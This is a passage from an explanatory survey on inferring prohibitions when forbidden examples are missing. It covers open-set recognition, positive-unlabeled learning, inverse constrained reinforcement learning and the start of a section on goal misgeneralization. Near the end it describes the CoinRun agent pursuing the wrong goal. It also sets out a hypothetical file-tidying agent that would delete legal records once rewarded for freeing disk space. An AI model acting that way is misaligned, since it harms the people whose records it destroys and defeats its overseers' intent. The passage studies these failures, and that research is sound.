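*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability means that a designer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Under the non-uniform definition, the learner only has to stop eventually with a good rule, and the number of examples it needs may have no general limit.

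| Assumption about known and unknown items | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A gap of at least a given width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known items fit in a region of limited size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the known items fit in a region of limited size |
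| They never coincide, and the known items occupy a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more measurements | Not with two or more measurements |
| The same, and the known items have a probability density, so they can't all lie on the region's edge | Yes | Not with two or more measurements |

The "no" in the top row holds even for a very simple family. Suppose every height between 0 and 1 metre is known except one exact value, and all the unknown animals have that height. If a tenth of the animals are unknown, accepting everything gives an error of 10%, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an error below 9%.

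When a gap separates known items from unknown ones, a simple learner can accept any item that is closer to an example than the width of the gap. No unknown item is that close to a known one, so the learner never acts wrongly, even after a single example. More examples only reduce needless refusals.

This is difficult to use in practice for two reasons. First, the designer has to know the width of the gap, which can't be learned from examples of cats, and a radius that is too large would include protected animals. Second, the number of balls grows quickly with the number of measurements. Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1. Five balls cover the range of one measurement, but covering every combination of ten measurements takes at least 3.9 billion. Real animals fill only a small part of that space, which may be why distance methods work as well as they do.

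### A protected animal that looks like a target

For a prohibition, the worst unknown is a protected species that closely resembles a target. Suppose a Felixer did as well on such animals as the softmax classifier did on unknown birds. Out of 1,000 look-alikes, it would accept 163 as known, and out of 1,000 cats, it would needlessly spare 238. The stricter threshold would change these figures to 97 and 411. Some of the accepted look-alikes would survive, because the machine might classify them as another protected species. But the acceptance rate is an average over 100 unknown species, and the classifier can accept one of them nearly every time even when the average is low.

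Raising the threshold further can't solve this if the network represents the two animals with the same features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate an unknown class from a known one when the two completely overlap in the network's features.

Information that separates the two species does help, such as the leg length that the Felixer's lidar detects, but a network trained to tell cats from foxes might never learn to use it. Labelled photographs of the look-alike help most, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that photographs of similar species are a partial substitute. Zoologists usually know the species that are missing from the training data well, so before using a machine in a new region, its operators can compare a list of the protected species there with the training data and collect photographs of any that are missing.

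### "Unfamiliar" and "protected" are different properties

A feral cat that is soaking wet or missing a leg may look unlike every cat in the training data, but it is still a permitted target. Tamang and colleagues describe a similar case, a dog in a raincoat. A koala may be protected and still look familiar, because the training data contain thousands of koalas. A quoll may be protected and look familiar only because it resembles a cat. A system that refuses only unfamiliar animals would still fire on the quoll, and on the koala unless it had a separate rule for koalas.

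Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning if protected animals look unfamiliar more often than permitted ones do. Suppose 10,000 animals pass a machine that would otherwise fire on all of them, and 100 are protected while the rest are cats. A detector flags 60% of the protected animals as unfamiliar but only 2% of the cats, which comes to 60 protected animals and 198 cats. A flagged animal therefore has a 23% chance of being protected, compared with 1% for any passing animal. Holding fire on flagged animals reduces wrongful actions from 100 to 40 but also causes 198 needless refusals. Whether the machine should then let the animal go or call a person is a separate decision.

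The benefit comes entirely from the detector flagging 60% of protected animals but only 2% of cats, and training data with no protected animals can only be used to estimate the 2%. If the protected animals look so much like cats that the detector also flags them 2% of the time, the machine still spares 198 cats but only two protected animals. Unlabelled photographs from the new site might reveal a cluster of animals missing from the training data, but a species that looks like the cats would be hard to find there too.

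## How do the three methods compare on the same data?

Suppose a weeding machine drives through a nature reserve that contains 10,000 plants. Of these, 9,700 are weeds, and the rest belong to two protected species: 200 are orchid A and 100 are orchid B. Botanists have marked 20 of the orchid A plants, all beside footpaths, and none of the orchid B plants, which look much like one species of weed. The machine photographs each plant, records its location, and either destroys it or leaves it alone.

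The results also depend on facts that the operators don't know. The footpaths cross only open ground, where 120 of the 200 orchid A plants grow. The other 80 grow under trees, which makes them taller and paler. Orchid A grows better in damp soil, so 160 of its plants are in the damp half of the reserve. Orchid B is equally common in both halves, and each half holds 5,000 plants.

### Three results for one reserve

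A presence-only model that uses all 20 sightings and background points from the whole reserve gives high scores only to the strips beside footpaths. A target-group background corrects for this by comparing the sightings with records of other plants, which also come mostly from beside the paths. The model may then show that orchid A is four times as common on damp soil as on dry. If the machine works only in the dry half, it destroys 40 plants of orchid A and 50 of orchid B, and needlessly spares 4,790 weeds. The other half of the orchid B plants survive only by luck. The model scores places, so it can't distinguish an orchid from the weed next to it.

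Positive-unlabeled learning uses the 20 marked plants as the labelled class and the photographs of the other 9,980 as the pool. If it learns perfectly what the marked orchids look like, it finds the 100 unmarked ones in the open and infers that there are 120 in total, of which botanists marked one in six. It misses the 80 under the trees because they look different. It also misses all 100 plants of orchid B, though in a sense this isn't a mistake, because the labelled class is orchid A.

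Open-set recognition needs several known classes, so suppose the makers add thousands of labelled farm photographs of common weeds. The machine spares every plant that the classifier labels "orchid A" or "unknown". Suppose the classifier correctly identifies the 120 orchids in the open, but labels 60 of the 80 pale ones "unknown" and the other 20 as weeds. It also labels 20 plants of orchid B "unknown", along with 5% of the weeds, some of which belong to species missing from the farm photographs.

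| Method | Orchid A destroyed (of 200) | Orchid B destroyed (of 100) | Weeds needlessly spared (of 9,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-only map | 40 | 50 | 4,790 |
| Positive-unlabeled learning | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Open-set recognition | 20 | 80 | 485 |

These counts don't show which method is best, because they come from invented rates and open-set recognition had extra labels. Suppose a machine spared a plant if any of the three methods marked it to be spared. Positive-unlabeled learning misses every orchid that open-set recognition misses, so the two together still leave 20 plants of orchid A and 80 of orchid B unprotected. If these plants are distributed like the rest of their species, with a fifth of the 20 and half of the 80 in the dry half, the machine would destroy 4 plants of orchid A and 40 of orchid B. It would also spare more than half of the weeds.

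The reasons for the misses apply more widely:

| | Presence-only modelling | Positive-unlabeled learning | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces the missing examples | Background points | An unlabelled pool | An assumption that new classes look unfamiliar |
| Output | A relative score for each place | A probability for each item | A known class or "unknown" |
| What it can't identify | How many individuals exist | The class prior, without a further assumption | Whether an unknown item is protected |
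| Shift that breaks it | Recording effort that changes along with the habitat | Unlabelled members that differ from the labelled ones | A new class that resembles a known one |

### One problem with two vocabularies

The first two columns of that table describe nearly the same problem. *High-dimensional Multi-class Classification with Presence-only Data* (2023) treats "presence-only" and "positive and unlabeled" as two names for one kind of data. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) describes an ecologist's data as one sample of places where the species is known to be present and another of places where its status is unknown. Sightings correspond to labels, and background points to unlabelled examples. Recording effort corresponds to the propensity score, and you can't separate either one from how common the labelled class is using labels alone.

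People in both fields can also mistake unlabelled examples for negatives. *Predicting distributions of invasive species* (2013) criticises models that ignore the chance that the species lives at or near a background point. A company makes the same error when it treats every unmarked file as harmless. The correspondence isn't perfect, because a plant is a definite item while a place can be any size. An ecologist's nearest equivalent to the class prior is the share of places that the species occupies, which rises with plot size.

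### How open-set recognition becomes positive-unlabeled learning

Open-set recognition can be framed the same way, although it starts without a pool. Suppose the machine first drives through the reserve and photographs every plant without destroying anything. The new photographs can then serve as the pool, and all the known classes together as one labelled class, "known". The task is to find the members of the pool that don't belong to that class.

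Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to separate known items from the pool also separates known items from new ones. Let h₀ be the density of known items with given features, h₁ that of new items, and π the share of new items in the pool. The density of the pool divided by that of the known items is then

(1 − π) + π(h₁ / h₀).

This rises whenever h₁/h₀ rises, so both ratios put items in the same order, and nobody needs to know π.

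A pool can reveal a group of new items even when each one looks familiar. Suppose orchid B looks exactly like a weed that makes up 1% of the farm photographs. Among 9,700 weeds, the machine should find about 97 plants with this appearance, but it counts 197. The excess suggests that about half of them are something new, but it doesn't show which ones. The machine could spare all 197 until a botanist has looked at them. A single orchid would have raised the expected count only from 97 to 98, a change too small to notice.

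Small groups are hard to find for the same reason. Blanchard and colleagues show that if a rule is worse than the best possible rule at separating the pool from the known items, its shortfall in finding the new items can be up to 1/π times as large, where π is the new class's share of the pool. If π is 1%, a rule that detects 0.1 percentage points less of the pool than the best possible rule can detect 10 points less of the new class.

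With several known classes, the designer can also solve one positive-unlabeled problem for each. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study this approach for cases where the known classes may become more or less common but each still looks the same. The designer estimates each known class's share of the pool, and the remainder is the new class's share. But the errors add up, so with ten known classes, overestimating each share by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the estimate for a new class with a 1% share to zero. Garg and colleagues therefore first estimate how the known classes' proportions have changed, resample the labelled data to match, and then solve a single positive-unlabeled problem. Their method, PULSE, was 10–25% more accurate than general-purpose methods on seven datasets.

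*HOpenCls* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate problems but avoids estimating the shares. It identifies land cover from images that record many wavelengths of light. An item counts as known if any of the separate classifiers accepts it. On one difficult dataset, the method beat its strongest rival by 8.2% in overall accuracy and by 38.9% on a measure that combines how many unknowns it found with how many of its rejections were correct.

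### When the familiar items change too

The count of 197 look-alikes could arise just because that weed is twice as common in the reserve as on the farms. Wald and Saria (2023) address this problem in *Birds of an Odd Feather*. Their first example is a Michigan hospital whose tool for predicting sepsis raised so many false alarms at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that staff turned it off. Patients with a new disease had arrived, but the mix of other patients had also changed, because at first only people with urgent needs came in.

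A common approach is to train a discriminator to tell old data from new and to treat the items that look most new as the novel class. Suppose thistles make up 30% of the old photographs and 70% of the new ones, while an orchid absent from the old photographs makes up 1% of the new ones. If the discriminator can label only one group "new", its error rate on equal amounts of old and new data is 30% if it labels the thistles and 49.5% if it labels the orchid. It therefore labels the thistles.

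Wald and Saria instead look for the rule that flags as many new items as possible while flagging at most a small share, β, of the old ones. With β at 1%, a rule that flags thistles is ruled out, but one that flags the orchid is allowed. Simple arithmetic explains why this works. Let π again be the novel class's share of the new data, a the share of the new data that the rule flags, and f the share of familiar items in the new data that it flags by mistake. Its error on the new data is

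π − a + 2(1 − π)f.

If f stays near zero, flagging more items reduces the error. Nobody can measure f directly, because nobody knows which new items are familiar. Wald and Saria therefore assume that anything rare in the old data stays fairly rare among the familiar items in the new data, and call this the "scarcity of unicorns". A weed that rose from 0.5% of plants to 20% would violate the assumption, and the rule might flag it as new.

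The tests used intensive-care records and gene activity in mouse cells, with one medical condition and one cell type, respectively, as the novel class. The novel class made up between 0.5% and 6% of the new data. The score was average precision, which is high when the top of a ranking contains few false alarms. The new method scored best in 13 of 15 runs on the medical records and in 7 of 8 on the cells. The discriminator averaged about 80% of the best score on each dataset. When the familiar items had not changed, the new method brought no improvement.

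*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari and Saria, 2025) extends the method to several known classes and larger neural networks. Its version, CoLOR, uses one part of the network to identify the known class and ten others to detect novel items. Each of the ten is trained to flag a different share of the new data, from 2% to 45%. CoLOR then keeps the one that flags the most new items in held-out data while flagging fewer than 1% of the old ones.

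CoLOR assumes that some available rule perfectly separates the novel class from the known ones, and that every kind of familiar item in the new data also occurred in the old data. Chaudhari and Saria prove that a weaker condition is not enough here, although it is enough for PULSE when each known class keeps its appearance. Suppose the old photographs include a few blue and a few grey rosettes, and the new ones show only rosettes, half of them blue and half grey. Either colour could be the novel class, and the data would be identical. Any rule that is right if blue is novel is wrong if grey is novel, so no algorithm can guarantee to do better than chance.

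In one experiment, the known classes were indoor scenes, and the novel class was a type of outdoor scene that made up about 7% of the new data. The researchers also changed the mix of familiar scenes, for example with more bakeries and fewer banquet halls. The figures below show average precision, for which a random ranking would score about 0.07.

| Method | Mix of familiar scenes changed | Mix unchanged |
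|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ANNA, a method designed for images | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Discriminator | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Unbiased positive-unlabeled estimator | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| PULSE | 0.15 | 0.20 |

CoLOR's advantage was smaller on data whose classes are harder to tell apart than a desert and a bakery. With small photographs of animals and flowers, CoLOR scored 0.33 and the discriminator 0.24. With product reviews, where the novel class wasn't perfectly separable, CoLOR scored 0.54 and the unbiased estimator 0.51. Orchid B, which resembles a weed, is probably closer to these harder cases. The other methods also caught up once the novel class exceeded about 30% of the new data, so CoLOR is most useful when the novel class is rare.

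If the known classes are all weeds, the 1% limit applies to needless refusals, not to the number of orchids destroyed.

### When the labelled class changes

The orchids under the trees pose the opposite problem, because they belong to the labelled class but don't look like its labelled members. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) show in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* that a system can still find such items if the other class stays the same between the setting where people made the labels and the setting of use. The system needs an unlabelled pool from each setting and the class prior in each.

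In the reserve, the first step would use the marked orchids and the pool from open ground to learn what weeds look like. The second would treat weeds as the labelled class and search under the trees for anything else. Suppose orchid A makes up 2% of the plants in both settings and everything else is a weed. No marked orchid is pale, but 19.6% of all plants in the open are, so 20% of the weeds must be pale. Under the trees, 21.2% of plants are pale. Weeds account for 19.6 percentage points of this, leaving 1.6 points for the orchids. Since orchids are 2% of the plants, 80% of the orchids under the trees must be pale, compared with none of the marked ones.

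This works only if shade leaves the weeds unchanged. If shade turned just one more weed in a hundred pale, the same calculation would give a share of pale orchids above 100%. The method also misses orchid B, which the first step counts as a weed because it grows in the open too.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested two methods that work in two steps and a third that does both subtractions in a single formula. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the labelled class contained 1s and 3s in training but 5s and 7s in testing, while the other class contained 0s and 2s throughout. Their methods misclassified 3.1% to 4.0% of the digits, against 30.9% for the ordinary non-negative estimator. In a harder experiment, they trained on spam from 2005 and tested on email from 2007. The legitimate email had also changed, which violated their main assumption. Their methods had error rates of 25% to 33%, against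 about 41% for the ordinary estimator, but a classifier trained with labels from 2007 was wrong only 0.6% of the time. When nothing had changed, the ordinary estimator was usually slightly better. The two classes were of similar size in all these experiments, so the results don't show how well the methods work when one class is as rare as the orchids.

### When a pool makes things worse

In *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data*, Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman (2022) adapted several one-class classifiers to use a pool, to test whether designers should always use one. One of these classifiers, DROCC, makes artificial outsiders by altering its labelled examples, and the adapted version alters items from the pool instead. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a representative pool, this change raised DROCC's average AUC from 0.72 to 0.79. DRPU, a recent positive-unlabeled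 method, scored 0.84.

An unrepresentative pool could reverse this order. In one test, the labelled class was birds and the pool contained birds, aeroplanes and cars, but the classifiers then had to reject cats, deer and dogs. DRPU's AUC fell to 0.51, hardly better than guessing, presumably because it had learned to separate birds from vehicles. The original DROCC, which never used the pool, scored 0.73, and the adapted version scored 0.88. The adapted version did slightly worse than the original in some other tests of this kind.

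Positive-unlabeled methods also performed poorly when the labelled class made up more than 90% of the pool. This applies to the reserve if weeds are the labelled class, because 97% of its plants are weeds. The adapted DROCC handles this case better because it matches the original when the pool contains only the labelled class.

Bagirov and colleagues suggest checking the pool before relying on it. The designer trains a classifier, compares its scores for labelled and pooled items, and returns to a one-class method if a statistical test finds no difference. In the reserve, such a result would be weak evidence that there are no orchids, because orchids make up only 3% of the pool and a third of them look like a weed. Botanists could learn more by examining 200 plants chosen at random across the reserve. They should find about six orchids, and about two of those would be the first labelled examples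 of orchid B.

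## Can a prohibition be inferred from watching permitted behaviour?

Many prohibitions are hard to label because people follow them without writing them down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who adjust their distance from other cars to the traffic, the weather and social norms. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such rules from records of what careful people do.

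Every record shows permitted behaviour, but we can also consider what people would have gained by behaving differently. If an expert passes up a more rewarding path, something on that path may be forbidden.

### A lawn that everyone walks around

A hypothetical park is a grid five squares wide and three deep. A lawn covers the middle three squares of the middle row, and the rest is paved. People enter at the left end of the middle row and leave at the right end, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. Walking straight across the lawn takes four steps, and going round it takes six. Everyone goes round, some along the top row and some along the bottom.

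The method gives each step a score, called a reward, which here is −1, so shorter walks score higher. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "always step towards the exit". A demonstration records the squares that one person visited and the moves they made. Given the reward, a planner can compute the best policy for a park where nothing is forbidden, which is to walk straight across.

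Nobody takes the straight route across the three lawn squares, so at least one of them must be forbidden, but the walks don't show which. Of the eight ways to mark three squares as permitted or forbidden, seven would explain why everyone goes round.

One more walk can settle which squares are forbidden. Suppose somebody walks from the middle of the top row to the middle of the bottom row in six steps, going round the end of the lawn. There were three shorter routes, each crossing a different lawn square and no other, so all three squares must be forbidden.

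If the lawn were thicker, say three squares by three, watching people avoid it would not show whether the centre square was itself prohibited, because every route to the centre first crosses an outer square. This hardly matters for a robot on wheels, but it matters for a drone, which could land directly on the centre.

### From shortcuts to a map

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It generates many paths that score better than a demonstration on the task's objective and obey every known rule, such as the limits on how a car can turn. Each of these paths must break the unknown rule somewhere. The algorithm then divides the map into cells and looks for a way to mark each one as permitted or forbidden so that no demonstration passes through a forbidden cell and every better-scoring path passes through at least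 one.

One illustration uses a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are about 34 million possible forbidden regions.

| Demonstrations | Regions that avoid every demonstration | Regions that also block every cheaper path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three regions differ only in two squares, and no further demonstration could tell them apart, because no task offers a shortcut through just one of those squares. Chou and colleagues also generalise the thick lawn example, proving that if a person moves at most a certain distance per step, demonstrations can identify only an outer shell of that thickness as forbidden.

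The algorithm marks a cell as certainly forbidden if no solution remains when it assumes the cell is permitted. Chou and colleagues call this estimate conservative because, under suitable conditions, it never marks a permitted cell as forbidden. For a prohibition, however, it is the less cautious choice, because it leaves unmarked every forbidden cell that the evidence doesn't settle.

### Choosing the likeliest prohibition

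Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible prohibitions by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose well:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / (sum of exp(R) over all allowed paths),

where R is a path's total reward. Suppose for simplicity that the park has only three routes, with rewards of −4 for going straight across and −6 for each way round. If nothing is forbidden, 79% of people should walk straight across. The chance that ten people in a row would all go round is then about 1 in 5 million. If the lawn is forbidden, the chance is 1, so the ten walks are 5 million times as probable under the prohibition as without it.

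Without a limit, this principle leads to the absurd conclusion that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden, because forbidding any path nobody took makes the remaining paths more probable. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one restriction at a time, choosing whichever removes the most probability from undemonstrated paths. They stop when the next restriction would bring the predicted paths only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones. With their preferred threshold, a restriction has to remove about a tenth of the remaining probability.

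An observer therefore doesn't learn a prohibition that nobody is tempted to break. Suppose the park also has a forbidden flower bed on a roundabout route of 14 steps. With the lawn off limits, only about 1 walk in 6,000 would pass the flower bed even if it were allowed. An observer would have to watch some 18,000 people before it became surprising that none of them had passed it. In Scobee and Sastry's test, on an artificial grid of 81 squares, one of the forbidden actions was a diagonal move up and to the left. The algorithm didn't find the rule against it, because the goal lay to the right and hardly anyone would have made that move.

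In another experiment, 16 volunteers were recorded walking round an obstacle on the floor, on a grid of one-foot squares. The reward had been estimated from earlier walks across the empty floor. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three squares elsewhere. A lower threshold might have found the missing squares, but it could also have produced more false ones.

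### Positive-unlabeled constraint learning

Real robots move through continuous space, where there is no list of squares to mark. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats the problem as positive-unlabeled learning. Every state in the demonstrations is labelled as permitted, where a state is a full description of the situation, such as the position of a robot's arm. The unlabelled states come from the paths of a planner built to find high reward. These paths break a constraint somewhere, but most also pass through many permitted states, and nobody has marked which states are permitted.

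The method, PUCL, repeats the following steps:

1. The planner looks for high-reward paths from the same starting points as the demonstrations, while avoiding whatever the method currently considers forbidden.
2. A filter discards any path that earns less than the matching demonstration. If the demonstrators may have been imperfect, a path must beat them by a margin.
3. Each state on the remaining paths gets a score, its average distance from the nearest one to three demonstrated states.
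4. States that score above a cut-off become "reliable" forbidden examples. The method also adds the state on each path that lies closest to these, because the true boundary may be nearer to the demonstrations than the cut-off allows.
5. A neural network learns to separate the demonstrated states from the reliable forbidden ones, and the planner must respect its verdicts in the next round.

In the park, the planner would go straight across the lawn in the first round. The states in the middle of the lawn are far from anyone's path, so the method uses them as examples of forbidden states. In the next round, the planner might cut a corner, which would provide examples nearer the edge. The method stops after a set number of rounds.

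PUCL also keeps the forbidden examples from every earlier round. Without them, a planner that had learned to avoid the middle of the lawn would supply no more data from there, and the network could start treating it as permitted again. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) tested an earlier version on three simulated tasks. That version already had such a memory, but it relied on the random-labelling assumption, which here means that the planner and the experts must spend their time in much the same permitted places.

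Peng and Billard argue that the distance method needs only a weaker condition, that every state is either permitted or forbidden. This doesn't seem to be enough, because a permitted state that no demonstrator visited can also be far from all the demonstrations.

They tested PUCL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | What was forbidden | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a robot arm in two dimensions | An obstacle made of two ellipses | 4 |
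| Moving a robot arm in three dimensions | Tall cylinders | 10 |
| The same, with the obstacles known | Speeds above a limit in each direction | 30 |
| Running with a two-legged "half-cheetah" described by 18 numbers | Everything behind a certain line | 30 |

The main baseline was MECL, which extends Scobee and Sastry's principle to neural networks. Another baseline treated every state on the planner's paths as forbidden. A third was a variant of PUCL that replaced distance with a statistical model of the demonstrations.

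The unsafe rate is the share of steps on which the trained robot broke the true rule. The overlap is the size of the region both truly forbidden and marked as forbidden, divided by the size of the region that is either. On the speed task, PUCL had an unsafe rate of 3.5% and an overlap of 0.87, compared with 28.1% and 0.77 for MECL. PUCL also did better than MECL on both measures in the two obstacle tasks. With the half-cheetah, PUCL had the best overlap but the second-best unsafe rate.

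In a further comparison on the three-dimensional obstacle task, the robot broke the rule on 0.47% of steps. The learned forbidden region covered 94% of what was actually forbidden, but more than half of that region should have been permitted. These needless restrictions did little harm for this robot because it still had room to reach the goal.

A robot can therefore have a low unsafe rate even if it has learned the constraint poorly. In their other paper, Peng and Billard reran a published comparison in which MECL had seemed to learn a constraint better than a simple classifier. The two methods had learned equally accurate constraints, and the difference came from how heavily the training procedure penalised violations. Peng and Billard recommend measuring the learned region directly, as well as the robot's behaviour.

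### When the premises fail

All of these methods compare what people did with what would have earned more, so an error in the assumed reward leads to an error in the inferred prohibition. If people go round the lawn because there is a café on the way, a planner that counts only steps will infer a ban that doesn't exist. Missing a real ban is more dangerous. Suppose the lawn is forbidden, but the modeller thinks grass is tiring and subtracts two points for each lawn square. Going straight across then loses seven points and going round loses six, so the detour is already the better route and the method doesn't detect the ban.

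One might try to learn the reward and the prohibition together, but different combinations can explain the same behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show why the choice between them matters. Suppose a shortcut earns 10, the way round earns 9, and everyone goes round. A ban on the shortcut explains this, and so does a penalty of 2 for using it. If the way round later becomes worse and earns only 7, a robot that has learned the penalty will take the shortcut, which still earns 8. A robot that has learned the ban will not. (A related method, inverse reward design, treats the stated reward itself as evidence of what its designer wanted.)

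The experts must also be close to optimal. If people may take walks up to 50% longer than necessary, a six-step walk shows only that routes of fewer than four steps are forbidden. The straight route across the lawn takes exactly four steps, so we can't tell whether the lawn is forbidden. Chou and colleagues dealt with this by treating slightly more efficient paths as probably forbidden and much more efficient ones as certainly forbidden. When they tried this with people steering a simulated car, the resulting map was less accurate than in their other experiments.

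Inferring a prohibition depends even more on the demonstrators' obedience than on their skill. Scobee and Sastry's method can't learn a prohibition that any demonstration violates, so if even one of a hundred walkers crosses a lawn, it can't learn that the lawn is off limits. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this restriction in future work.

The last premise is that a planner seeking reward would enter the forbidden region if it were allowed to. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls an action "non-critical" if the expert never takes it and it offers no more reward than what the expert does. The absence of such an action from the expert's behaviour is no evidence that it is forbidden. Published tests seldom expose this weakness. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, for example, simulated robots run more easily backwards than forwards and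 the forbidden zone is behind them, so seeking reward takes them into it.

Suppose an agent learns to tidy a company's files by watching clerks whose only goal was to put each file in the right folder. Deleting a legal record would not have helped the clerks, so we can't infer from their never doing it whether it was allowed. The company could easily decide later to reward the agent for freeing disk space. Deleting records would then earn the agent reward, and the rules it learned from the clerks don't cover deletion.

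Demonstrations of several tasks help in inferring prohibitions, because each task makes different shortcuts attractive. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) develops this idea for tasks that share one set of rules. The approach can only reveal prohibitions on shortcuts that were attractive in at least one of the tasks.

### Why many prohibitions fit the same behaviour

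Even with the right reward and perfect experts, the demonstrations do not determine a single prohibition. Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a path that detours round the middle of a map and three different forbidden regions that are all consistent with it. Only the region in the middle explains the detour, while those at the top and bottom have little effect on where anyone would go. The usual solution is to choose the smallest prohibition that explains the behaviour, which *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still describes as the field's aim.

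The smallest prohibition that explains the observed behaviour allows every action whose status is in doubt. A designer who cares more about preventing wrongful actions than avoiding needless refusals would want a larger forbidden region. Liu, Luo and colleagues learn a range of plausible values for how permissible each action is in each state, rather than committing to one answer.

In PUCL, the cut-off distance determines what is marked as forbidden. Suppose people walk down the middle of a pavement two metres wide, around a lawn six metres across. The lawn starts one metre from their tracks, and its centre is four metres from them. A cut-off of one metre marks only the lawn. A cut-off of 20 centimetres also marks most of the inner half of the pavement, and one of five metres marks nothing. The walks are identical in every case, so we can't tell from them which cut-off is right.

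Peng and Billard acknowledge that infinitely many constraints are valid and that the cut-off reflects the user's belief about how large the forbidden region is. For the half-cheetah, they chose it by supposing that about 80% of the states reached by an unrestricted planner were forbidden, which amounts to assuming a class prior.

More demonstrations can narrow the set of possible rules if they are well chosen. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, from December 2025, describes a way to generate the demonstrations most informative about the unknown rule. In the park, this would mean asking somebody to walk from the top of the lawn to the bottom before recording another hundred people walking from left to right.

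Some ambiguity remains however many demonstrations there are. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree, and so never heads for one too fast to turn away. A rule that forbids only collisions and a rule that forbids every state from which a collision is inevitable lead to the same driving, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish between them. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inference recovers the second rule.

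The inferred region depends on the vehicle. In simulations, Qadri and colleagues trained the method on about 200 demonstrations from an agile car and about 200 from a sluggish one, both avoiding the same round obstacle. The sluggish car's region was larger because it had to start turning sooner. An agile car using this region would stay farther from the obstacle than necessary. The agile car's region covers little more than the obstacle itself. A sluggish car can use it safely if it plans far enough ahead, but if it only checks its current position, it will detect the danger too late. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several kinds of vehicle and keeping only the area all the inferred regions share, which should roughly match the obstacle.

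The planner also has to break the rules to supply forbidden examples. This is harmless in a simulator, but many systems have no accurate one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method learns from these how the robot responds to commands. It then slightly changes the expert's commands in a short stretch of a demonstration and predicts what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more total reward, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats it as a probable violation. They prove that it must be a violation if the expert was perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact, though they don't expect either condition to hold exactly in practice.

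In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions was 0.707. The main earlier method scored 0.425, even though it also had records of behaviour that might include violations. For every method, the comparison marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden, so it tested whether a method could locate the forbidden region but not whether it could estimate the region's size.

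On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the same rival method. For a four-legged robot with a forbidden zone, violations fell from about 82 per 1,000 steps to about 15. The limitations Zhang and colleagues list include the need for a known reward and the reliance on predictions about places that no demonstration visited.

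## Why can an agent learn the wrong goal when the telling cases are rare?

A developer who already knows what is forbidden can write the prohibition into the reward instead of inferring it from other people's behaviour. The agent then learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. But it can earn almost all the available reward in training and still learn a different goal from the intended one.

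The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent that learned to do this well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to head for the end, which had earned the same reward during training as getting the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

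This failure is easy to miss, because the agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

An agent that fails for lack of skill instead dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this kind of failure by changing the contrast of the game's images. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings. A more accurate model makes the agent more competent, including at pursuing the wrong goal if it has learned one.

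The CoinRun agent received its reward only for getting the coin, so the reward wasn't badly written. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "goal misspecification" for a reward that doesn't capture what the developer wants, and notes that an agent can have this problem and misgeneralize its goal at the same time.

### How rare is too rare?

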